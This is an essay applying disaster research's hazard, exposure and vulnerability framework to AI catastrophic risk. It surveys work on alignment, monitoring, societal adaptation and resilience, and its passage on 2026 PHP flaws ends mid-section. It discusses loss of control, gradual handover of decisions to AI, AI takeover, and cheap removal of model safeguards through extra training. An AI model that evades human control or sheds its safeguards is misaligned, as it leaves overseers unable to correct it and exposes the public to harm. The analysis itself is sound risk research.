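# Hazard and vulnerability in AI catastrophic risk

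## Hazard, exposure and vulnerability in disaster research

Disaster researchers study why events such as earthquakes, floods and epidemics do as much harm as they do, and they start by separating the event from the harm. In January 2010 an earthquake of magnitude 7.0 struck Haiti and, by the official count, killed more than 200,000 people. Six weeks later an earthquake of magnitude 8.8, which released several hundred times as much energy, struck Chile and killed a little over 500. The strength of the earthquakes cannot explain why so many more people died in Haiti. Researchers call the earthquake the *hazard*, and to explain the harm they also look at who and what was in its way (*exposure*) and how easily the shaking could hurt them (*vulnerability*).

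The hazards in catastrophic AI risk come from AI models. A model might help someone make a biological weapon or shut down a power grid. It might also act against human wishes when people can no longer correct or stop it, which the field calls loss of control. Much of the field's research examines what models can do, what they tend to do, and which safeguards their developers should add. Some researchers think too little of it concerns the hospitals, power companies and governments that would be affected. Judging that criticism requires separating the hazard from the vulnerability of the people and institutions exposed to it, and disaster researchers have argued for about fifty years over how to do so.

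### The vocabulary

The UN General Assembly's *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental expert working group on indicators and terminology* (2016) gives the standard definitions. A hazard is a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. Exposure is the presence of people, housing, infrastructure and other tangible assets where a hazard can strike. Vulnerability is the set of physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make people and assets more susceptible to a hazard's effects. Two neighbours on the same flood plain are equally exposed, but if one of them lives in a bungalow, walks with difficulty and has no insurance, that neighbour is much more vulnerable.

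The UN experts define coping capacity separately from vulnerability, the conditions that make people susceptible to a hazard. Coping capacity is the ability to manage adverse conditions or disasters with the skills and resources available. PreventionWeb's *Capacity*, an explainer on the UN's disaster information site, warns against treating it as the opposite of vulnerability, since poor and vulnerable people have capacities too. The distinction matters in practice because a household can rarely change the economic and political conditions that make it vulnerable, but it can learn first aid or find a second source of income.

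The UN list doesn't define adaptive capacity. The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, defines it as the ability to adjust to potential damage, take advantage of opportunities or respond to consequences. Neither body gives a time scale for its term, so the difference between coping and adapting is vague. Here, coping capacity means absorbing and responding to a shock in its immediate aftermath, and adaptive capacity means planning for risks and adjusting to them over years. Resilience is the broadest of these terms because it includes both coping and adapting. The UN General Assembly defines it as the ability to resist, absorb, adapt to and recover from a hazard's effects in good time while keeping essential functions going.

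### The risk equation

A common shorthand for how the pieces combine is:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) applies the framework of hazard, exposure and vulnerability to AI. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. The paper first illustrates the framework with a chemical plant that might leak. Using less dangerous chemicals reduces the hazard, building the plant far from any town reduces exposure, and giving the workers protective clothing reduces vulnerability.

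They call the equation "notional", and its multiplication sign means only that the terms interact. In some cases, though, the terms can be multiplied as numbers. Suppose a river floods one year in a hundred, 1,000 houses worth £200,000 each stand on the plain, and a flood destroys 30% of each house's value. The expected loss is then 0.01 × 1,000 × £200,000 × 0.3, or £600,000 a year. The UN's 1992 glossary treated this as the general case, defining risk as the product of hazard and vulnerability, with vulnerability a percentage of loss. The 2016 text defines risk more loosely, as a "function" of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity, without specifying the function's form.

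There are good reasons not to take the risk formula literally. There is no agreed unit for how badly prepared a hospital is. The factors also affect one another. For example, an embankment that keeps a river away from one town can make the water deeper and faster for the next. Hendrycks and Mazeika define "hazard" to include both the severity of a danger and its prevalence, then weight by the probability of each hazard to get an expected risk. Taken literally, this comes close to counting frequency twice.

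The chemical plant does not quite fit a single product either. Distance protects the town and does nothing for the workers, while the clothing protects the workers and does nothing for the town. With *w* for workers and *t* for townspeople, a more faithful version would be:

Risk = Hazard × (Exposure*w* × Vulnerability*w* + Exposure*t* × Vulnerability*t*)

In this formulation, the hazard is a common factor. A safer chemical helps everyone at once, whereas exposure and vulnerability have to be reduced group by group, which is a reason to work on the hazard where possible. However, one reduction in vulnerability can help with many hazards. A town with a good burns unit, for example, is better off after a house fire as well as after a leak.

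Multiplying the factors does correctly show that the effect of each depends on the others. If any factor is zero, there is no harm, and reducing vulnerability prevents more harm when the hazard is large than when it is small. Hendrycks and Mazeika also give a version that divides the product by the ability to cope, and they add that this ability may be zero if people lose control of a strong AI system.

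### From hazards to vulnerability

The idea that people contribute to their disasters is old. In a 1756 letter to Voltaire about the previous year's Lisbon earthquake, Rousseau suggested that the crowding of the city had added to the toll. For much of the twentieth century, however, researchers mostly studied the physical event. *At Risk* (Wisner, Blaikie and colleagues, 2003), a textbook of the vulnerability approach, sorts the older explanations into a crude kind that blamed the violence of nature and a subtler kind that blamed people's misjudgement of nature, which led them to rebuild repeatedly where floods, storms, landslides or earthquakes had already destroyed their settlements. In this older view, population growth and a lack of modernisation also contributed to disasters, and economic progress would eventually bring safety.

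Wisner and colleagues' criticism of the older school is perhaps a little harsh. In *The Environment As Hazard*, one of the books they criticise, Burton, Kates and White rejected the phrase "acts of God" and described natural hazards as extreme events that human acts and neglect make more dangerous. Wisner and colleagues' real complaint is that nobody in this tradition asked how society leaves some people so much more vulnerable to harm than others. An executive who lives in a Californian canyon for the view has chosen the landslide risk, whereas a street trader lives in a hillside slum in Rio de Janeiro because the work is nearby and there is nowhere else to go. A trader who survives a landslide may also lose home, tools and savings all at once.

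The break came in the 1970s, when Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner argued in "Taking the naturalness out of natural disasters" (*Nature*, 1976) that disasters had become more frequent although the earth and the climate had not become correspondingly more violent. The growing vulnerability of populations, they argued, had to be the explanation. In *Interpretations of Calamity*, Hewitt (1983) then attacked the "dominant view" of hazards research, objecting in particular that researchers and officials treated disasters as separate from ordinary life, as though a flood had nothing to do with land prices or wages in the years before it.

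When an earthquake struck Guatemala in 1976, slum dwellers in the capital and Mayan villagers in poor highland towns died at the highest rates, while the middle class lived in better houses on safer ground. A journalist called it a "class-quake". This line of research produced the slogan that there is no such thing as a natural disaster. PreventionWeb's *Stop writing about Natural Disasters* explains that an earthquake is natural, but it becomes a disaster only when it hits people whose earlier decisions, or whose rulers' decisions, have put them in danger. Kelman and Golding's *Unnatural hazards* argues that because a hazard only sometimes ends in disaster, vulnerability must make the difference.

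A difference in deaths between two disasters can be attributed to vulnerability alone only if the hazards and exposure were alike. Disaster researchers often compare two earthquakes from December 2003. One of magnitude 6.5 killed two people in central California, and four days later one of magnitude 6.6 killed about 25,000 in south-eastern Iran. Their magnitudes and depths were similar, which makes the comparison more informative than most. But the Iranian earthquake struck very close to the city of Bam, while the Californian one struck a sparsely populated area, so exposure explains some of the difference in deaths. Weak mud-brick houses explain much of the rest, though two cases are not enough to determine how much.

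The leading figures of the vulnerability school also accept that hazards matter. Wisner and colleagues call it "plainly wrong" to ignore the role of hazards. Their example is Lake Nyos in Cameroon, which in 1986 released a cloud of carbon dioxide that killed 1,700 villagers in their sleep, rich and poor alike. They leave mass extinctions and nuclear war out of their book, and they treat the Black Death and the influenza of 1918 as cases that show the limits of their approach, because in pandemics of that size people seem to have died largely regardless of social position. These limits matter when applying the approach to AI catastrophe. The evidence behind it comes mostly from events that some people in the same place survived much better than others, and the worst AI scenarios may not be of that kind.

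The slogan also loses some of its point when the hazard is an AI model, because it was aimed at the habit of blaming nature, and nobody thinks AI models are natural. Wisner and colleagues set technological hazards aside because a book meant to show that people help to cause "natural" disasters gains little from studying hazards that people obviously created. They do say that vulnerability assessment is relevant to technological disasters too. But people can't prevent earthquakes, so the work has to go into buildings, land use and preparation. Developers and governments can change what an AI model does and who may use it, which gives them a choice about where to direct effort that mostly doesn't exist for earthquakes.

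### The terms applied to AI

In a hypothetical case, a criminal group asks an AI model to look for a way into a hospital's computer network. The model finds a flaw in the software that staff use to log in from home, and helps the group write a program that encrypts the hospital's files. The group then demands a ransom for the key.

| Term | In the hospital case | A measure that would help |
|---|---|---|
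| Hazard | The model's skill at finding flaws and writing attack code, its readiness to do so on request, and the criminals who make the request | Training the model to refuse; arresting the group |
| Exposure | The records, machines and patients that the attack can reach | Taking scanners and drug pumps off the internet |
| Vulnerability | How badly care suffers once the attack gets in | Dividing the network into sealed parts; keeping copies of records offline |
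| Coping capacity | Working on paper, sending ambulances elsewhere and restoring files in the first days | Regular drills |
| Adaptive capacity | Replacing old machines and changing purchasing rules over the following years | A budget and staff for the purpose |
| Resilience | Keeping the wards open through the attack and returning to normal afterwards | Offline records, drills and a replacement budget together |

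The hazard here includes the criminals as well as the model, because neither would do this particular damage without the other. The UN's experts define the term more narrowly. They include human-induced hazards but exclude armed conflict and other social instability subject to humanitarian and national law, so their definition would exclude a state's AI-aided attack in wartime, which the definition here includes. Hendrycks and Mazeika use a separate word, "threat", for a hazard with intent to exploit a vulnerability. Using "hazard" for both is simpler, as long as one remembers that a hazard with intent, unlike a storm, can look for weak spots.

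Security engineers use "vulnerability" for a bug that lets an attacker in. Below, such a bug is called a "software flaw", and "vulnerability" keeps its meaning from disaster research. The two are connected, but a hospital with a dozen unrepaired flaws may lose only an afternoon of work to an attack if it has good offline records, while one with a single flaw and no copies may lose a month. Repairing a flaw does not always fit into one row of the table. It reduces exposure if the flaw was the only way in from outside, and vulnerability if the flaw would have let an intruder already inside spread from the billing office to intensive care.

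### Where to draw the boundary

Some of this untidiness comes from the concepts themselves. The UN's 2004 glossary noted that some disciplines used "exposure" for the physical side of vulnerability, and the term did not get its own entry until 2009. For hazards, UNISDR (2015), the UN disaster office under its earlier name, preferred the term "physical" to "natural" because urban growth, environmental damage and climate change shape the floods and storms themselves.

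The boundary matters more in AI because the same piece of research can fall on either side of it. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide AI safety research into four areas and match them to the terms of the risk equation. Robustness research, which helps systems withstand attacks and unusual situations, reduces vulnerability. Monitoring, which detects misuse or hidden behaviour, reduces exposure. Alignment research, which tries to make systems less inclined to deceive or seek power, reduces the hazard. Systemic safety, their name for work on wider problems such as malicious uses of AI and poor collective judgement, reduces all three.

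This makes good sense if what needs protecting is mainly the AI system and the people who run it. Hendrycks and Mazeika's worked example suggests this view, since they describe anomaly detection, a form of monitoring, as reducing an *operator's* exposure to hazards. However, they do not put it in those terms, and they also discuss risks at the level of institutions and society.

Here society is the thing to protect, which changes how research areas are assigned to the factors. To the hospital, a model is a smaller hazard if it resists attempts to trick it into writing attack code, or if its developer notices the criminals' requests and closes their account. Robustness and monitoring, when a developer applies them to its own model, therefore reduce the hazard, as alignment does. Hendrycks and Mazeika's scheme spreads safety research across all the factors of the equation, but when society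 is the unit, three of the four areas work mostly on the hazard. People using different schemes can therefore agree about every project in the field and still disagree about whether it neglects vulnerability.

The same technique can also fall into different categories depending on who uses it. If the hospital relies on an AI system to read scans, making that system harder to fool reduces the hospital's own vulnerability. A hospital monitor that spots an intruder early and cuts off the rest of the network reduces what the attack can reach. For a patient waiting for surgery, the hazard is the hospital's failure, whatever caused it.

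## The case for giving vulnerability more weight

*Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024; first published as a paper in 2018) makes the fullest case that catastrophe researchers neglect vulnerability. Liu and colleagues argue that the study of existential risk has "perhaps even collapsed into" the study of existential hazards. Researchers list things that could kill everyone, such as an engineered pandemic or a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals, and then look for ways to stop each one. If they consider vulnerability at all, they usually do so for a hazard already on the list. Liu and colleagues would like them to start from society as well, and ask how it could break.

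The "boring apocalypse" of the title is a slow collapse in which no single event looks like the end of the world. They express the idea by moving the word "existential" from one term of the risk equation to another:

Existential risk = Hazard × Existential vulnerability × Exposure

The hazard can then be ordinary, such as a crop disease in a world that depends on a few staple crops. Liu and colleagues draw on histories of fallen civilisations, in which small shocks sometimes brought down societies that had no slack left. Those societies were separate, and people elsewhere carried on, but according to the chapter there is now, in effect, one global civilisation, so a collapse could spread everywhere. That may be right, but Liu and colleagues give no estimate to support their suggestion that slow paths to catastrophe could be more likely than sudden ones.

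Liu and colleagues use AI as their first illustration. When they wrote, most work on AI catastrophe concerned whether and when a superintelligence could arise, and how to give it acceptable goals. They accept that a superintelligence could end humanity, but deny that one is necessary. Better AI surveillance could help governments catch someone engineering a pandemic, but it could also help a totalitarian regime find its opponents, or help a military locate a rival's hidden nuclear weapons, which would make deterrence less stable. Unemployment, automated cyberattacks and propaganda might not be catastrophic in themselves, but they could leave governments too distrustful to cooperate on AI, engineered pathogens or climate change. This last example supports the case for vulnerability best, because a breakdown of cooperation makes people more vulnerable to nearly every hazard, while the surveillance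 cases could also be classed as new hazards.

Liu and colleagues also worry that a government that pays for technical AI safety research or more vaccine production could claim to have dealt with the risk and put off slower, costlier reforms. They call this a "moral hazard", the economists' term for protection that encourages carelessness. They don't name a government that has done this. Vaccine production reduces vulnerability rather than the hazard, so the warning seems to apply to any simple fix that a politician can point to, on either side of the debate.

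### Four kinds of vulnerability

Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how they came about, partly following the law's distinction between omission, negligence and intention.

- **Ontological** vulnerability comes with being human. People need food, water and air almost without interruption, so a long volcanic winter could starve them.
- **Passive** vulnerability comes from failing to act. When Liu and colleagues wrote, the technology for an asteroid defence existed and nobody had deployed it.
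- **Active** vulnerability comes from what people have built or organised carelessly. National power grids are so centralised and so alike that a solar flare could disable large parts of them.
- **Intentional** vulnerability is a weakness that someone keeps on purpose. An intelligence service may find a software flaw in critical infrastructure and leave it unrepaired, hoping to use the same flaw against a rival state.

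The categories are useful because they help identify who could reduce different vulnerabilities. Regulation cannot remove the need for food, but a government can fund an asteroid defence, a grid operator can divide its network, and a legislature can require intelligence agencies to report the flaws they find. The typology separates vulnerabilities from hazards less well. Liu and colleagues list misaligned, "apocalyptic" AI as an intentional vulnerability, but hardly anyone intends an AI to be misaligned, and in this report's terms it is a hazard.

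### Why researchers look at hazards first

Nathaniel Cooke, in an essay edited by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, makes a similar complaint about effective altruists and the forecasting communities close to them. Cooke thinks they treat catastrophes as "Acts of God", in which one hazard strikes at random and affects everyone alike. This view shows in tables that give each hazard its own probability. The philosopher Toby Ord published the best-known one, and Cooke objects that people base major life decisions on it without asking how any of the hazards would kill everyone.

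In Cooke's counterexample, climate change, inequality and AI-powered misinformation push a group of eco-terrorists towards killing everybody. They steal the means to engineer several pathogens, release them at airports around the world, and succeed largely because governments respond too slowly. This would appear under synthetic biology in a table of hazards. The table's total could still be right if the estimate for synthetic biology already allows for slow governments, but someone using the table to decide what to fund would not learn that a faster government response could have saved most of the victims.

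There is fairly little evidence that these communities think this way. Cooke admits that it is hard to document an absence, and relies on a then-unpublished survey of leading texts and on effective altruism conferences whose lists of interests name only hazards. As further evidence, Cremer and Kemp (2021) report in *Democratising Risk* that Liu and colleagues' paper had 24 citations on Google Scholar by May 2021, compared with 1,046 for two papers by Nick Bostrom that set out the standard definition of existential risk. They call the comparison imperfect, and Bostrom's papers had been out for much longer.

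Cremer and Kemp also try to explain what they call the field's "crude hazard-centrism". They trace it to technological determinism, the belief that someone will build any sufficiently useful technology whatever anyone else does. A researcher who believes this sees little point in studying how people come to be exposed to a technology, or the political and economic forces behind it. The only task left is to make sure that the safer technologies arrive first. Cremer and Kemp prefer to ask how much an event would add to the overall danger, given the condition of the world it strikes. For instance, an eruption much smaller than the supervolcanoes Ord's book considers could be catastrophic if it cut off infrastructure that many countries rely on.

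Some of Cremer and Kemp's recommendations also address the hazard itself. They want researchers to take bans and moratoriums on dangerous kinds of AI seriously, and cite the 1976 convention against the hostile use of weather modification as a sign that states can give up a technology. They object mainly to treating the hazard's arrival as given, so critics of hazard-centrism can end up asking for stronger action on the hazard than the people they criticize.

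### Alignment and the vulnerable world

In 2025 the complaint reached alignment research itself. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, assumes that someone will eventually build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. He then asks whether aligning it would make anyone safe. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Understanding nature more deeply brings benefits and weapons together. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and modern materials, and also to nuclear bombs.
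2. Nature may permit a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could kill most of humanity. Bostrom calls this the vulnerable world hypothesis.
3. ASI would find such recipes sooner and let less skilled people follow them.
4. An aligned system may refuse to help, but other people will build systems that don't, or remove the safeguards. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful with pandemic agents.
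5. Alignment makes AI systems better products, which attracts money and speeds up the race towards ASI.

Nielsen concludes that alignment work speeds up the arrival of dangerous capabilities while leaving the world just as vulnerable to them. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Paul Christiano developed it as a safety technique, and it made ChatGPT polite enough to become one of the fastest-adopted consumer products in history.

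The argument depends heavily on the fifth step, since if alignment research had no effect on the speed of development, it would at worst be insufficient. The ChatGPT example shows that a safety technique can help sell a product, but not how much later a comparable product would have arrived without it. Nielsen cites the debate over this question but offers no measurement. The fourth step seems stronger because it requires only one careless or malicious developer.

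Nielsen also uses "vulnerability" somewhat differently from disaster researchers. A recipe for ruin is a hazard, and a world is vulnerable in Bostrom's sense if such a hazard exists and nothing stops people from using it. The remedies still overlap, and include screening orders for synthetic DNA, building defensive technologies, and strengthening the institutions that would have to govern powerful new actors. Nielsen doubts that society's usual method of allowing innovation and fixing problems as they appear will keep working over the medium term. He expects some attacks to be much easier to carry out than to defend against.

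### Changing society while capabilities stay fixed

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) try to answer what a minister or a hospital manager ought to do, a question that critics of a research field can leave open. They define societal adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI without changing which capabilities developers create or how those capabilities spread. Climate policy already distinguishes mitigation, such as cutting emissions, from adaptation, such as building sea walls. The paper quotes an OECD estimate that adaptation receives 27% of climate finance.

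They divide the path from a new AI model to serious harm into five steps and look for a way to intervene just before each one. Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends an employee a personally tailored email to trick them into giving access to the company's systems.

| Step | In the phishing example | What could be done just before it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A developer trains a general-purpose model that can write convincing messages | Train the model to refuse harmful requests |
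| Diffusion | The model becomes available to many users, including the criminal | Release it in stages; close the accounts of customers who break the rules |
| Use | The criminal has the model write emails to an arms manufacturer's staff | *Avoidance:* make staff names and contact details harder to find; threaten credible punishment |
| Initial harm | An employee falls for an email and the criminal gets into secret files | *Defence:* train staff; flag suspicious emails; let very few people open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval |
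| Impact | The criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses | *Remedy:* plant false documents among the real ones; give staff who know what the documents leave out less reason to work for that state |

Measures before the first two steps change capabilities or who has them. The other three kinds are adaptation, but adaptation isn't the same as reducing vulnerability. A threat of punishment acts on the criminals, who are part of the hazard as defined here. Hiding the staff directory and keeping most employees away from the secret files both reduce exposure. The false documents come closest to reducing vulnerability because they make a successful theft less damaging.

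Bernardi and colleagues apply the same scheme to a gradual loss of control, in which companies, governments and armies hand more and more decisions to AI. Avoidance would mean restricting automation in high-stakes roles until the systems have proved trustworthy. Defence would mean human approval, audits and protection for whistleblowers. As a remedy, governments could remove harmful AI systems from decision-making roles, much as antitrust agencies break up companies.

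They present these as aids to brainstorming, and some fit awkwardly. Their defences include research to ensure that AI systems act as people wish even where people can't supervise them, which is alignment research under another heading. And the remedy of removing a harmful AI decision-maker is unavailable once people have lost control in the strict sense.

### Cheaper training and spreading capabilities

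Bernardi and colleagues argue for adapting mainly because limits on capability become harder to enforce as AI gets cheaper. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3. If the price kept falling tenfold every two years, a capability that costs $100 million to create would cost $1 million four years later. A government that wanted to control it would have to watch a few companies at first, then hundreds, and eventually perhaps private individuals.

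More recent figures mostly show faster falls, but they measure something else. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the price of using a language model of a given ability may be falling between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of ability. It also cites a study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold a year on another. The slowest of these rates amounts to about a tenfold fall in two years.

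These are costs of running a model, whereas Bernardi and colleagues' argument concerns the cost of training one. Cheap running helps a terrorist group a great deal once it can download a capable model, but not while its only access is through a company that monitors its customers. The speed at which downloadable models catch up is therefore more relevant evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. That makes a permanent gap look unlikely, but the comparison uses general measures such as science questions and user ratings, so it doesn't settle how soon home computers will match the best models at hacking or weapons design.

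Bernardi and colleagues make two further arguments that don't depend on price. First, safeguards fail in ordinary ways. Some developers release models without them, small teams can remove them cheaply, and models leak, as Meta's Llama did a week after the company began sharing it with researchers. Second, limits on capability also block good uses. A model that lacks virology knowledge is less useful to terrorists, but also to students and vaccine researchers. If society adapts well enough, it can safely let more people use the model.

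### Adaptation buffers

A limit can still work if it applies only to the most advanced models. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), distinguishes policies that target the frontier as it advances from policies that target a fixed capability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. Governments can track the enormous numbers of advanced chips needed to train a frontier model, but a fixed capability gets cheaper every year after it first appears. Toner compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

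Toner was responding to a proposal to keep misusable AI away from terrorists indefinitely. She accepts most of the worry behind it, including that a single attack could kill thousands or millions of people. Her alternative is to use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between when a frontier model makes a dangerous capability foreseeable and when almost anyone can have it. During that time, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, plan for recovery from large cyberattacks, and help power and water companies rework their security. She stresses that these are rough ideas and that she is not a specialist.

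Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping the newest models closed for a while, which delays its end. Better forecasts of dangerous capabilities also lengthen it by moving its start earlier. By 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that can help novices create known pathogens.

However, the trend that makes limits on capability hard to sustain also shortens the time available for adapting. Toner wrote that it often took only a couple of years for a capability to move from a world-class computing cluster to a gaming chip. Epoch AI later put the lag at a year or less. A hospital that needs five years to replace its old machines would have to start based on a forecast, before anyone had demonstrated the capability, unless somebody held the capability back. The short lag makes adaptation a weaker substitute for controlling models, though it is also a reason to start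 adapting early. Toner acknowledges that adaptation might fail if progress is very fast or several threats arrive together.

### Resilience over nonproliferation

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and argue that the primary defences against misuse have to lie outside the model, however well its developer trains it. They also use phishing as their example. Reading public profiles, choosing whom to write to and composing a persuasive email are innocent tasks on their own. Only the attacker's own program combines them into an attack, and a model asked to write the email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can work whether a person or an AI wrote the message. These defences worked against human fraudsters and can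 be improved to deal with attackers who use AI.

The example of a persuasive email favours Narayanan and Kapoor's argument because such emails have many honest uses. A request for help making a virus more lethal is suspicious in almost any context, so a model is much more likely to refuse it correctly. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that alignment deters casual wrongdoers and has made models less offensive and biased. For dangerous biology, they would place the main controls where people buy materials and order DNA.

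They conclude that policymakers should centre their strategy on resilience and reject nonproliferation, which means trying to stop powerful AI from spreading. In their view, nonproliferation concentrates power in a few companies and takes good tools away from defenders. For years, security engineers have used programs that automatically find software flaws at a scale no person could match. Although anyone could download these programs, on balance they made software safer because software makers had better access to their own code than attackers did. Hospitals rarely have that advantage over attackers when it comes to the software they buy.

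Kapoor and Narayanan changed their tone a little in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026). They still call nonproliferation brittle, because one cheaper training method could break the single chokepoint it relies on. But they now say that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. They put the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities at a few months at most. This figure is not comparable with Epoch AI's lag for home computers, because they count access through a company's paid service as public. They also expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be in real danger, because they lack the capacity to defend themselves.

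Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments have done little to build resilience, despite its usefulness, because it requires many agencies, legislators and private operators to work together, and decades of accumulated veto points have made the US federal government bad at such coordination. A restriction on AI companies needs only a decision by the executive, and it puts the burden on the firms that created the risk. This explanation gives a more concrete mechanism for Liu and colleagues' warning about easy fixes. It also counts somewhat against resilience as a plan, since a measure that governments reliably fail to carry out will not reduce much harm.

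### Resilience as a competitive advantage

Self-interest might persuade countries to give vulnerability more weight where appeals to safety have not. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND in July, starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents. Perrow held that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little slack for correcting errors. Companies are now putting AI agents into such systems, and Jackson expects "normal AI accidents" to follow. Jackson argues that countries that think of AI as a sprint to the most advanced model will then misjudge the competition. The sprint leads into a marathon, in which success depends on the benefit left after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption.

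Jackson describes four possible futures in which AI brings large benefits, with costs that range from small in the first to overwhelming in the last. In the middle two, costs and benefits are nearly equal, and a runner-up whose costs are only 5% lower can overtake the country that got advanced AI first. Suppose, for example, that the leading country gains $100 billion a year from advanced AI and loses $90 billion. A rival starts three years later and also gains $100 billion a year, but loses only $85.5 billion. The rival nets $14.5 billion a year against the leader's $10 billion, so its total passes the leader's in the tenth year. If the leader loses only $10 billion a year, a rival that starts three years late with 5% lower costs needs more than 500 years to catch up. The argument for resilience as a competitive strategy is therefore strong only if AI turns out to be very costly, as Jackson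 more or less acknowledges.

The measures Jackson suggests are mostly cheap and fairly ordinary. People who let an AI agent manage their money should keep a second account that it can't reach. A firm can cap how many orders another firm's agent may place in an hour, so that a mistake doesn't lead to thousands of deliveries. Power companies should remain able to run their systems without AI, and data centres need a way to cut off one customer's misbehaving system without shutting down everyone else's. Jackson compares these measures to firebreaks. However, a firm may decide not to pay for protection if it expects to suffer from its neighbours' carelessness anyway. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, scholars noticed the same problem in the protection of critical infrastructure. Jackson thinks firms would need to collaborate, or governments to lead, to overcome it.

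### A complement or a replacement

Hardly any of these authors want to stop work on the hazard. Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation a complement to limits on capability, and also recommend staged release and testing before deployment. Liu and colleagues say the field has not been focusing on the wrong things, and they make an exception for hazards so overwhelming that only prevention would matter. Cremer and Kemp want hazards studied alongside everything else. Toner wants adaptation to be the main response to misuse, and would delay the spread of models to allow time for it. Narayanan and Kapoor also put resilience first, but are much warier of giving governments the power to impose such delays.

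Nielsen comes closest to arguing that work on vulnerability should replace work on alignment. In a postscript of June 2025, he says he doesn't want anyone to build unaligned AI. But he believes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely. He advises people to ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society. He thinks building capacity elsewhere is nearly always better at the margin, though he admits he can't see a complete path to success that way.

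Toner, Jackson, and Narayanan and Kapoor disagree more sharply about AI that acts against human wishes. Toner excludes AI takeover from her argument because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools and none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. None of Jackson's four futures includes human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor think that hardened infrastructure and other defences outside the model would also be the main protection against misaligned AI. However, they regard catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative risk they discuss, and they expect people to remain in control of how organisations use AI. Someone who doesn't share that expectation could accept nearly everything they say about phishing and still want most of the effort to go into making the models themselves safer.

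## How vulnerability builds up: the pressure and release model applied to AI

A hospital can replace its old scanners and be safer for a while, but if its budget stays the same it will have old scanners again in ten years. The pressure and release model is used to trace weaknesses like this back to their origins. Piers Blaikie, Terry Cannon, Ian Davis and Ben Wisner introduced it in the first edition of *At Risk* in 1994 and kept it in the second. Cooke recommends it to people who study global catastrophes, but cautions that it was meant for natural disasters, not technological ones or deliberate attacks.

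### From root causes to disaster

Wisner and colleagues compare a disaster to a nutcracker that squeezes people between two arms. One arm is the hazard. The other is vulnerability, which builds up in three stages:

1. Root causes are the large, slow-changing forces that decide who has power, land and money, such as an economic system or a past conquest. People often take them for granted.
2. Dynamic pressures are the more recent and specific processes through which root causes create danger. Rapid urban growth, debt and a shortage of trained people are typical examples.
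3. Unsafe conditions are the weaknesses present when the hazard arrives, such as flimsy houses on a steep slope or families without savings.

"Release" means reversing this chain. Relief workers and engineers can improve unsafe conditions, but Wisner and colleagues expect new ones to appear unless someone also addresses the pressures and root causes behind them.

One of their examples is the Irish famine that began in 1845, when the hazard was potato blight, a mould-like organism that rots the crop. English conquest and the confiscations that followed had given most Irish land to a small class of landlords (a root cause). Tenants had little security and paid their rent from grain and livestock, and as the population grew they divided their land into ever smaller plots (dynamic pressures). Only the potato could feed a family from so little ground. By 1845 about three million people ate almost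 nothing else, and many of them grew the same variety, which had little resistance to blight (unsafe conditions). The British government limited relief because of its faith in free markets (another root cause). About a million people died. The blight also ruined potatoes in Belgium, the Netherlands and Prussia, where far fewer people died.

Ireland also shows how hard it is to credit a release to one stage. In the summer of 1847, government soup kitchens fed up to three million people a day, but the government closed them that autumn. When the potato crop failed again in 1879, very few people starved. Land reform deserves little of the credit. It eventually changed a root cause by making most tenants into owners, but it began in 1870 and had made little progress by 1879. Death and emigration had already removed most of the families on tiny plots, and emigrants were sending money home.

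### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a free programming language that generates pages for about 70% of the world's websites. In October 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run programs on someone else's server.

Both flaws came from the way PHP recovered from errors. PHP limits the memory that each page request can use. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that a request that reached this limit at the wrong moment could leave half-finished data behind, and PHP would later treat it as valid. On some servers, an attacker could trigger this without logging in, before any of the website's own code ran. The second flaw left PHP pointing to memory from an earlier request, which a later request could then misuse.

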